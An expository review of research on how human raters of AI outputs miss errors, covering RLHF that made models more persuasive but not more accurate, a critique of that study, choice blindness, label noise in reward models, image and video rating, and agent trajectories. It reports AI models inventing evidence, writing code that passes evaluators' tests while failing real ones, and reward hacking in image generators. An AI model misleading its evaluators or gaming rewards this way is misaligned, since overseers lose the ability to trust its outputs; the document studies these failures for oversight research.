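If raters overlook errors in persuasive text, training on their ratings could make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a small language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage on screen and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve competition problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on test cases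 they wrote themselves. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and did not tell them which version of the model they were judging.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One was task-specific and based on people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question. The other was general and based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests. It had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

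In all three cases, evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The error rate in the table is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, calculated only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
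|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An evaluator who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time, so 58.5% is worse than guessing. Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct, and the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. Each false positive therefore came from an evaluator who thought a wrong output was probably or certainly right.

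The evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, or the argument switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

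Carelessness does not explain the increase in errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

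The three-minute time limit probably mattered. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words), or very roughly 3,700 English words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, an evaluator could look for a few quotations but could not check an argument about the whole passage, even though the evidence was there. Wen and colleagues did not try other time limits, so we don't know how far the false positive rate would have fallen with 15 minutes.

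As a control, the researchers trained the same models to maximise true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong outputs more convincing.

### Training without the passage

The reward for question answering had a flaw that the paper did not mention. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage. Each scored an argument from only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Such a model can learn what correct arguments tend to sound like, but it cannot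 check whether a quotation comes from the passage.

The model in training also received only a small part of the passage, because the code cut it to about 480 tokens, around a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same option, A or B, almost every time. Because it could not find the right answer and gained nothing from trying, it could earn more reward only by arguing better for whichever option it chose.

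They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer base model, Llama 3.1, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. An appendix instead reports a rise from 36% to 70%. Early in training, many replies ran out of space before reaching an answer, which may help explain the lower starting figure.

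Because they changed several things at once, they also ran a version with the newer model and prompts but the passage cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which was how they defined reward hacking, so the newer model or the prompts must have removed that pattern. The definition is also narrow, since it misses cases where a model becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same.

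Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain the model on programs or with the task-specific reward, which had produced the increase from 41.0% to 65.1%. They argue that the task-specific version had the same fault. For programs, they found that the training code limited solutions to 384 tokens and cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. These limits could have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read, but they did not test this.

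Nobody has measured how often people would accept the wrong answers of the model that reached 72%. This matters because a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. Suppose training also raised this model's false positive rate from 41% to 65%. Evaluators would have accepted a wrong answer on about 21% of all questions before training (41% of the 51% the model got wrong) and on about 18% afterwards (65% of the 28% it got wrong). Users would be slightly better off overall, but a wrong answer would be much harder to catch.

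Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They regard this as clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they dispute that this experiment shows it happening in a standard RLHF process with paid annotators, and they think the effects it found are probably inflated. Wen's team told them that it had deliberately limited the reward model's information because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

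For question answering, the training therefore shows the effect of missing evidence more than the effect of ordinary RLHF. The reward model lacked evidence, like the rater in the software installation example, who could not tell from the log whether the agent had stopped a failure or hidden it.

This setup is partly realistic. Raters who compare summaries of a long report may never open the report, and many do not finish reading the responses. A reward model trained on their choices would learn from judgments made without reading the report. Training a model on questions it cannot answer is much less realistic, because a competent developer would try to avoid it.

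Evaluators with the whole passage on screen, three minutes and a financial incentive accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge unable to check them. The critique does not invalidate this measurement. Because the evaluators had the evidence, these were reconstruction errors, made under time pressure. It is still unknown how often standard training, with full passages and better reward models, produces arguments that cause such errors.

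### Defending a choice someone else made

Raters may also have no settled judgment to report. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they covertly handed people the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. In later experiments on moral and political opinions, which people presumably hold more firmly, participants detected a third to a half of the swaps.

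In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the rating of AI outputs. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot replies and picked the better one. After half the choices, the worker saw a single reply on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and was asked for a reason. Four of these ten times, the reply shown was the one the worker had rejected. Workers did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

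In one case, the worker had picked a reply that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which stated that Lucifer was a planet. The worker praised this second reply for giving specific and accurate information.

Workers reacted in several different ways to the swaps counted as undetected. A swap counted as detected only if the worker explicitly wrote that this was not the reply they had chosen, so criticizing the reply was not enough. AI models classified the explanations, with some manual checks. Of all 200 explanations, 34.5% described features of the reply the worker had chosen and 21% described features of the swapped one. Another 35.5% were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". When Wu asked afterwards, 40% of workers showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had not objected to any. Some may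 have assumed that the website had made a mistake and decided not to dispute it with the people paying them.

The experiment's main limit is that the swap happened after the worker had chosen, when an ordinary annotation system would already have saved the choice. The experiment didn't alter that choice or test whether it was right. A worker could read both replies carefully, pick the better one for good reasons, and still fail to object to a swap a few seconds later. The 91% figure therefore shows that people monitor and remember their choices poorly. It doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, since every label could be right.

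Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices, and a fluent explanation can look like evidence of careful judgment. Wu's results undermine this possible safeguard, because explanations for undetected swaps were about as long as explanations for choices raters had actually made, and took about as long to write. If people can explain a choice they did not make, their explanations for other choices may also be partly invented.

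An older experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu cites, is better evidence that choices themselves can be arbitrary. They asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Here the irrelevant factor, position, came before the choice and affected it. An equivalent test for AI outputs would change their order or layout and check whether the same rater picks differently.

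Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. This is more direct evidence about label quality than the swaps are, but the participants and the original labelers were different people and may have had different tastes. To measure unstable judgment, researchers need to ask the same person the same question again, which Wu leaves for future work. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict about harm on 18.6% of prompts.

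In a version of the experiment with 15 AI models as judges, Wu told each model that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the models had first given only a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still corrected the error almost every time. At least some judges seem to need their original reasons in the conversation to notice a swap, which fits the view that the method mainly tests memory.

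### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu's next experiment tested how much harm wrong labels do, whatever their cause. Wu took 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot replies and randomly reversed the labels on between 10% and 50% of them. Wu then trained two types of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels.

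Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is how often it ranks the preferred reply higher, and it changed little. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. The average margin, the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, fell much faster. It halved with 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu concludes that a developer who watches only accuracy would not notice the damage.

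The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain the difference between the two measures. Suppose 80% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. If a random 30% of labels are reversed, the share of labels that favour A becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

and the fitted difference in value falls from ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, to ln(0.62/0.38), about 0.49. The margin is now roughly a third of its original size, but A still wins, so accuracy on this pair does not change.

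Wu's results on rankings are more informative than the halving of the margin, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor would reduce the margin without changing how the reward model ranks replies. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently, and with 30% reversed it ranked 20% differently.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate replies, and judged the quality of the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. Picking the top-scoring reply helped less as more labels were reversed. With half of them reversed, it was no better than picking at random, as expected, since reversing a random half of the labels makes them random. But even this useless reward model gave its chosen replies higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who tracked only those scores would think the replies were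 steadily improving.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins in one test, and on the 30% with the largest margins in another. Errors on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal. They made the smaller model change its verdict on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for errors on the clear pairs. Rater mistakes would therefore do more damage if most of them occur on close comparisons. Wu found that AI judges were easier to mislead when their preference was weak, but did not test this with people.

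None of these tests measures how many labels are wrong in practice, and that number can't be calculated from the 91% of swaps that went undetected. Random reversals are also a milder problem than a mistake most raters share, such as preferring assertive replies that contain errors. The same kind of people label the test comparisons, so the usual accuracy measure would probably not reveal a shared mistake.

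### Which errors each design can isolate

The experiments differ in what they hold fixed, and this determines which explanation they can support.

| Comparison | What raters had | What changed | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues, misstated requests | The request and the output | Style of the output | Reconstruction error |
| Hosking and colleagues, factual errors | The output, and time to look facts up | Style of the output | A mixture of missing evidence and reconstruction error |
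| Poelitz and colleagues, board hidden or shown | The same message about the same move | Access to the board | Missing evidence |
| Wen and colleagues, verdicts on answers | The full passage, for three minutes | Whether the model had been through RLHF | Reconstruction error under time pressure |
| Wu, swapped choices | One reply, after the choice | Which reply the page showed | Poor memory for a choice |

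The remedy depends on the row. Showing people the board prevented more wrong acceptances than any change to the message did. Similar access would not have helped Hosking's workers, who could already see the request. They might have needed more time, better pay or a pointer to the suspicious sentence, perhaps from an AI-written critique.

Both experiments on persuasive text share a weakness. An instruction to write assertively changes an answer's content as well as its tone, and so does RLHF, so the errors that raters missed in one version were not always the errors they caught in the other. A cleaner experiment would plant the same error in two versions of a text that differ only in tone, and show each version to different raters. It could also record which reply the raters preferred, then point out the error to some of them and ask them to choose again. This would show how often a reconstruction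 error changes the label, which none of these studies measured.

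## Experiments on what raters of images and video miss

People can take in a picture much faster than a page of text, but a fault may take up only a small part of it. In the largest experiment to measure how long people need to find such faults, participants tried to tell AI-generated pictures from photographs.

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, asked visitors to a public website to distinguish 450 generated pictures of people from 149 photographs. In the main phase, 37,568 visitors gave about 540,000 answers. After a visitor's first five pictures, each picture stayed on screen for a randomly chosen length of time.

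| Viewing time | Correct answers on generated pictures | Generated pictures on which visitors did no better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |

For photographs, accuracy rose from 72% with one second of viewing to 77% with five, then levelled off. Viewing times were random, so the extra time must have caused the improvement. The figures leave out pictures that more than 90% of visitors got right, so they provide little evidence about glaring faults.

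Extra time helped more with some kinds of fault than others. The researchers labelled the faults in 218 of the harder pictures. Given one second, visitors recognised 59% of the pictures with anatomical faults, such as malformed fingers, and 55% of those with functional faults, meaning objects that could not work as drawn, such as a guitar with slack strings. With unlimited time, accuracy rose by 18% for functional faults and by 11% for both anatomical faults and stylistic ones, such as waxy skin.

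People also seem to check bodies more than objects. When visitors chose to explain why they thought a picture was generated, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional faults, although functional faults were slightly more common than anatomical ones in the labelled pictures. The comparison is rough because an AI model sorted the comments, and the comments covered more pictures than the researchers had labelled.

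### Why another experiment found almost no ability

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran a similar test in which 165 users averaged only 54% accuracy. They had no time limit and spent an average of 7.3 seconds per picture. Fast answers were close to chance, and users were more accurate when they looked longer.

The choice of pictures probably explains most of the difference. Pavão ran each prompt several times through Midjourney v7, a newer version than Kamali and colleagues had used, and kept the most realistic results. Kamali and colleagues also selected realistic pictures, but they wanted a range of faults among them. To measure the effect of selection, they generated 482 more pictures from 39 of their prompts and kept them all. The hand-picked pictures were harder to recognise than 84% of these. Pavão's pictures also mostly showed one man or woman, and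 in the larger experiment single portraits were harder to recognise than full-length figures.

Pavão did not assign viewing times, so slower answers may have been correct more often partly because more careful users took longer. Looking longer cannot help if a generated picture contains no visible fault, so the low score may be largely due to missing evidence. In the larger experiment, by contrast, the improvement with time shows that people had overlooked something in the picture. Neither average applies to generated images in general.

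### Choosing the better picture is a different task

A rater who compares two outputs usually knows that both are generated, so she has no particular reason to hunt for faults. She may see a malformed finger and decide that it doesn't matter. Features such as glossy skin help people recognise a generated portrait, but may also make them like it more.

In *Human vs. AI* (Moeßner and Adel, 2024), 200 people each classified 60 pictures as photographs or generated, and marked any area that had influenced them. When they correctly recognised a generated picture, they pointed to a specific area 65% of the time. When they correctly accepted a photograph, they relied on a general impression 71% of the time. This suggests that people often accept a picture by assuming that the parts they haven't examined are fine. They also saw faults that were not there, naming a specific area in 63% of the cases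 where they mistook a photograph for a generated picture.

In the eye-tracking experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, people took 11 seconds on average to read a prompt and choose between two images, with no time limit. But they looked at each image for only a little over two seconds, which falls between the one-second and five-second conditions in the viewing-time experiment. They reported low confidence on only about 10 of their 60 choices. The image they looked at first did not predict which one they chose, so an image does not seem to win just because it catches the eye.

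*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reports that crowd workers took median times of 14 to 18 seconds per rating task.

### A fused finger and a duller picture

Suppose a rater sees two pictures of a person holding a cup, each for one second. One is vivid but shows two fused fingers around the cup, and the other is correct but rather dull. A rater who doesn't inspect the hand in the vivid picture will probably assume that its fingers are separate, as they normally are. That assumption is a reconstruction error, because the fused fingers are visible on the screen.

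To estimate how many raters notice, take the 59% of visitors who recognised pictures with anatomical faults after one second. Some of them were guessing, since visitors also called 28% of real photographs generated at that speed. If everyone who saw no fault answered "generated" 28% of the time, the share who noticed something, *n*, satisfies

$$n + (1-n)\times 0.28 = 0.59$$

and *n* is about 43%. At five seconds, the corresponding figures are 63% and 23%, and *n* rises to 52%.

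Now suppose that vividness is worth 1 unit to the rater and a fused finger costs 2. A rater who misses the finger puts the vivid picture ahead by 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 73% chance of winning. A rater who notices puts it behind by 1, which gives it a 27% chance. Over many raters who look for one second, it wins

$$0.57 \times 0.73 + 0.43 \times 0.27 \approx 0.53$$

or 53% of the time. The likelier label is that the picture with the fused finger is better. A reward model fitted to these labels would put it ahead by about 0.13, although it is worth 1 unit less to anyone who sees it properly. With five seconds, the vivid picture wins 49% of the time. The majority is then right, but the reward model learns a difference of only 0.04 against the fused finger.

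The values of 1 and 2 are invented, and a larger penalty for the finger would give the right label even at one second. The noticing rates come from people who were looking for signs of AI, so raters who are only asked which picture is better may notice less, though they usually have more than a second to look. The experiments on change blindness suggest that comparing two similar pictures is also hard.

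### Marks on faulty regions

Preference data provide more direct evidence when raters also say what is wrong. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected such reports for about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of users' choices between generated images. Three annotators judged each image. They marked points that looked implausible or did not match the prompt, clicked the words in the prompt that the image got wrong, and scored the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. *ImageDoctor* (2025), which trains a model to diagnose faults using the resulting dataset, RichHF-18K, reports that there were 27 annotators in total.

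Liang and colleagues found that only about 10% of the generated images in Pick-a-Pic were free of implausible details. If faults were spread at random, both images in a pair would be flawed about 81% of the time. A user who picks the better of two flawed images cannot record that both are flawed.

PickScore is a reward model trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic users. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the annotators' scores for matching the prompt, but only 0.01 with their scores for plausibility. A similar network reached 0.39 for plausibility after Liang and colleagues trained it on the annotators' scores, so the type of network does not explain PickScore's result. PickScore had learned to compare images made from the same prompt, whereas these correlations compare images across prompts. That difference could lower both correlations, but it would not obviously remove only the correlation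 with plausibility.

So the model apparently learned very little about implausible details from the users' choices. The users may have missed the faults, seen them but cared more about the prompt, or faced two images with equally bad faults. The dataset can't be used to tell which. It also can't be used to find faults that all three annotators missed, because their marks are its only standard of what is wrong with an image.

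Asking about plausibility separately produced a useful signal. The researchers trained a model to predict the annotators' scores and used it to select training images for Muse, an image generator. Six people then compared the plausibility of images from the old and new versions of Muse. They favoured the new version in 52% of comparisons and the old one in 17%.

Later datasets are larger or more detailed. *MagicMirror* (2025) contains 343,269 images labelled by type of fault, and for a subset of them annotators described what each fault was and where it appeared. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (2026) introduces a model that predicts boxes around faults, so that training can reward or penalise separate regions of an image. Marking regions may also change how raters look at an image, which trials of rating interfaces could test.

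Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, give examples from a later version of Pick-a-Pic in which the preferred image has an obvious local fault or unnatural colour. They don't report how common such cases are. To avoid relying on human choices, they took professional photographs and had a weak image model redraw the most prominent region of each, which often damaged it. They trained generators to favour the original. Such pairs could also test raters, because the experimenter knows where the damage is and could count how often people overlook it.

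### Attractive faces and image quality

Raters can also see a picture accurately and still answer a different question from the one they were asked. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality and others by aesthetic preference, and all of them rated how attractive each face was.

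The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, because these should have been of similar quality. People tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge quality, and more so when asked for their aesthetic preference. The study was small, and people rated attractiveness after ranking, so they may have adjusted some ratings to fit their rankings. Still, the result resembles Hosking and colleagues' finding that people's general impression of a text affects their answers about specific errors.

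Mannering and colleagues used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard in which less attractive real faces competed against more attractive generated ones. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning roughly two-thirds of comparisons. On such a leaderboard, a developer could gain points by making faces prettier without making the images any better.

They then edited 40 facial attributes in 100 photographs, such as age, hair colour and face shape, and measured how the edits changed the scores of five reward models trained on human preferences. In four of the models, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, at between 0.49 and 0.68. In the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30. The instructions for ImageReward's raters stressed fidelity and match with the prompt, and the raters described and scored the images before ranking them. This may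 have reduced the bias, but ImageReward also differs from the other models in other respects.

Some researchers try to separate these judgments in advance. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) describes an evaluation in which 249 annotators answered separate questions about whether the image matched the prompt and about its quality, so that looks would have less influence on the judgment of the match. The answer buttons stayed hidden briefly to discourage hurried responses.

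### How image generators drift

Small biases in ratings can matter more after training, when a generator produces whatever the reward model scores highly. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with HPS, a reward model based on human choices between images. Its HPS scores rose, but it became worse at including the right objects, and the colours in its pictures became unnaturally intense.

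The researchers also assembled 202 pairs in which one image had a structural fault, such as a distorted object, and the other had none. HPS scored the faultless image higher in 108 pairs (53%), close to chance, while ImageReward did so in 68%. However, the trained generator produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs under every reward tested, including one based on an object detector, so human ratings can't be the only cause of such faults. The rewards for detecting objects and matching the prompt produced the simple pictures centred on one object, so this experiment gives no reason to attribute those pictures to human taste.

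*Too Vivid to Be Real?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested for a bias towards strong colours by varying only the saturation of real photographs. PickScore, ImageReward and two other preference-trained models gave higher scores to unnaturally vivid versions. This controlled comparison is good evidence about the reward models.

The evidence that preference training makes generators oversaturated is weaker. Fang and colleagues found that most generators produce more saturated images than real photographs, even when the prompt asks for realism. But raising the guidance scale, a setting that makes generators follow the prompt more closely, also tends to intensify colours. When the researchers lowered it in the affected parts of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, without changing the model, the saturation gap with real photographs fell from 0.15 to 0.07. SRPO, the generator with the most realistic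 colours in their tests, had been trained on human preferences.

The direction of the drift also depends on the reward model. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports that training one generator to fill in missing parts of pictures with a version of HPS as the reward model led to overly bright images with vivid colours, while PickScore favoured dim lighting and muted colours. This is hard to reconcile with PickScore's higher scores for vivid photographs, unless its bias varies with the type of image.

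*Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested the reward model HPSv3 with prompts that asked for an unpolished look. HPSv3 scored clean generated images that lacked this look higher than deliberately unpolished photographs. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 3,200 prompts that checks whether a generator can still vary faces, styles, layouts and lighting on request. The paper describes trained generators that produce similar glossy or overexposed images for very different prompts.

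The drift towards gloss and strong colour can happen even if raters miss nothing. Fang and colleagues had three trained annotators rate the colour realism of each image, and the ratings agreed closely. People can also dislike the result. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), human evaluators preferred photorealistic images to the stylised "AI look", although the photorealistic ones came from the researchers' own method. A plausible explanation is that raters slightly favour the more vivid of two ordinary pictures, and training then pushes the generator well beyond the range they compared.

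### Ratings of video

A video can look good in every frame and still show something impossible. For *GeneVA* (2025), a dataset of judgments on generated videos, participants labelled faults in shape, motion, physics and appearance, and could draw boxes around them. They also scored each video on its visual quality and how well it matched its prompt. OpenAI's Sora scored notably higher on both than two other generators.

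These labels show which faults people found worth reporting but are a poor guide to what people missed. Participants could report at most five faults per video, a limit meant to keep them from scrutinising the video too closely. Software also filled in the position of each box between frames, so the data do not show exactly when a participant saw the fault.

The experiments on missing kicks suggest that very short faults are easy to overlook. The cut in the football clips lasted only about four frames at 25 frames per second. Raters might likewise credit a generated player with a kick when the foot never quite reaches the ball. To test this, researchers would need to show raters two versions of a clip that differ only in the frames where the foot should meet the ball, and ask them to score the quality of each.

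In 2001, David Hands and Steve Avons reported that damage to a television picture lowered ratings more when it came near the end of a clip, and that its duration had little effect. Later work by Alex Mackin, Fan Zhang and David Bull found that viewers rated video with higher frame rates as better, though the improvement shrank as frame rates rose and varied between scenes. Both studies used camera footage and asked about picture quality. Raters of generated video also have to judge whether the events make sense, and a smooth clip with a clean ending may still contain an impossible event in the middle.

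## Evidence on ratings of agent trajectories

A software agent can spend hours editing files, querying databases and filling in web forms, and there is little to see during much of this work. Raters see a record of the agent's trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it went through, and each kind of record leaves out different facts.

| Record | What the rater sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
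| Clip | A second or two of behaviour | What came before, and where the behaviour leads |
| Replay | A recording of the whole task | Files and processes that never appeared on screen |
| Log | Actions and their output, as text | Effects that produced no output |
| Screenshots | The display at certain moments | Changes in between, and the parts of a page outside the window |
| Final summary | The agent's account of the result | Anything the agent overlooked or left out |

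The agent being rated usually writes the final summary, which determines what the rater learns. In some tools, the agent also describes its own actions in the log. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a preliminary study of people supervising agents. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one visible in the screenshot. Participants typically compared the final screenshot with the result they expected, and went through the history only if the two differed.

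Reading a complete log is also becoming less practical as models complete longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes such tasks half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original measurements showed leading models' time horizons doubling every four months, and the November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer. If a skilled person would need ten hours for a task, a rater who spends ten minutes on it has less than 2% of that time. Checking is often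 quicker than doing, but a rater with so little time has to rely on a summary or read parts of the log and infer the rest, much as viewers of the cut football clips inferred a kick.

### Judging where a clip leads

Developers usually apply the Bradley–Terry formula to clips by comparing the sums of the rewards within them. The sum for a clip σ is its partial return, *R*(σ).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far the agent fell short of the best possible behaviour. Write *V*\*(*s*) for the value of a state, meaning the total reward that perfect behaviour would still collect from there. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

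$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

and the rater tends to prefer the clip with less of it:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}$$

A clip of perfect behaviour has a regret of zero. When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues use a version of regret that removes luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

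They illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car starts out safe but is heading for a crash when the clip ends. In clip B, a crash looks likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose the scrape carries a penalty of 1, the coming crash carries a penalty of 5, and nothing else matters.

| Clip | Value at the start | Rewards in the clip | Value at the end | Regret |
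|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| B: escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Clip A has the higher partial return because the crash comes after the clip ends, so the usual formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The regret formula gives clip B a 99% chance, which is closer to what most people would presumably choose.

Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on real choices using a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks add or subtract a dollar or two. Participants learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task or were not attentive enough, which left 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

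The regret formula predicted these judgments better. Its average error score was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made, so both formulas left a lot about individual choices unexplained. Better evidence for regret is that, among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

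That improvement depends on the value of the final state, which the clip does not show, so the rater has to estimate it by working out what could happen next. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only events they had witnessed, which would rule this out, although a rater who followed that instruction strictly would have to prefer the car that is about to crash. Participants in the van game could infer the next few moves fairly well because they knew the map and the prices, but someone who watches two seconds of an unfamiliar robot has much less information.

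*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives three conditions under which the two formulas agree: both clips start in the same state, both run until the task ends, and every action has a predictable result. The evaluator then has no later events to infer. Longer clips therefore reduce the disagreement, and asking for ratings after the consequences are known should too.

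A developer who uses the wrong formula can end up training the wrong goal. Suppose each step towards a destination gives a reward of −1. If every reward rose by 2, each step would give +1 and the best strategy would be never to arrive. When clips are of equal length, this change adds the same amount to both partial returns, so choices based on partial return fit a goal of arriving and a goal of wandering forever equally well. Choices based on regret distinguish the two goals, because the change reverses which moves are good.

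The distinction may matter less for chat assistants. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites work that derives the main method for fine-tuning language models from either formula. It also notes that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler to use.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The regret formula values the end of a clip as if the agent will behave perfectly from then on, but raters may expect it to make mistakes. Dandekar and colleagues, in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the perfect continuation with whatever behaviour the rater expects from the agent. Their example is a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is safe only if the car drives well, so two raters who both want it to arrive safely can disagree because one has more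 trust in its driving.

The experiment used videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car obey traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same path for the same length of time, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The analysis used 46 from each group and included only the answers they had given with extreme confidence.

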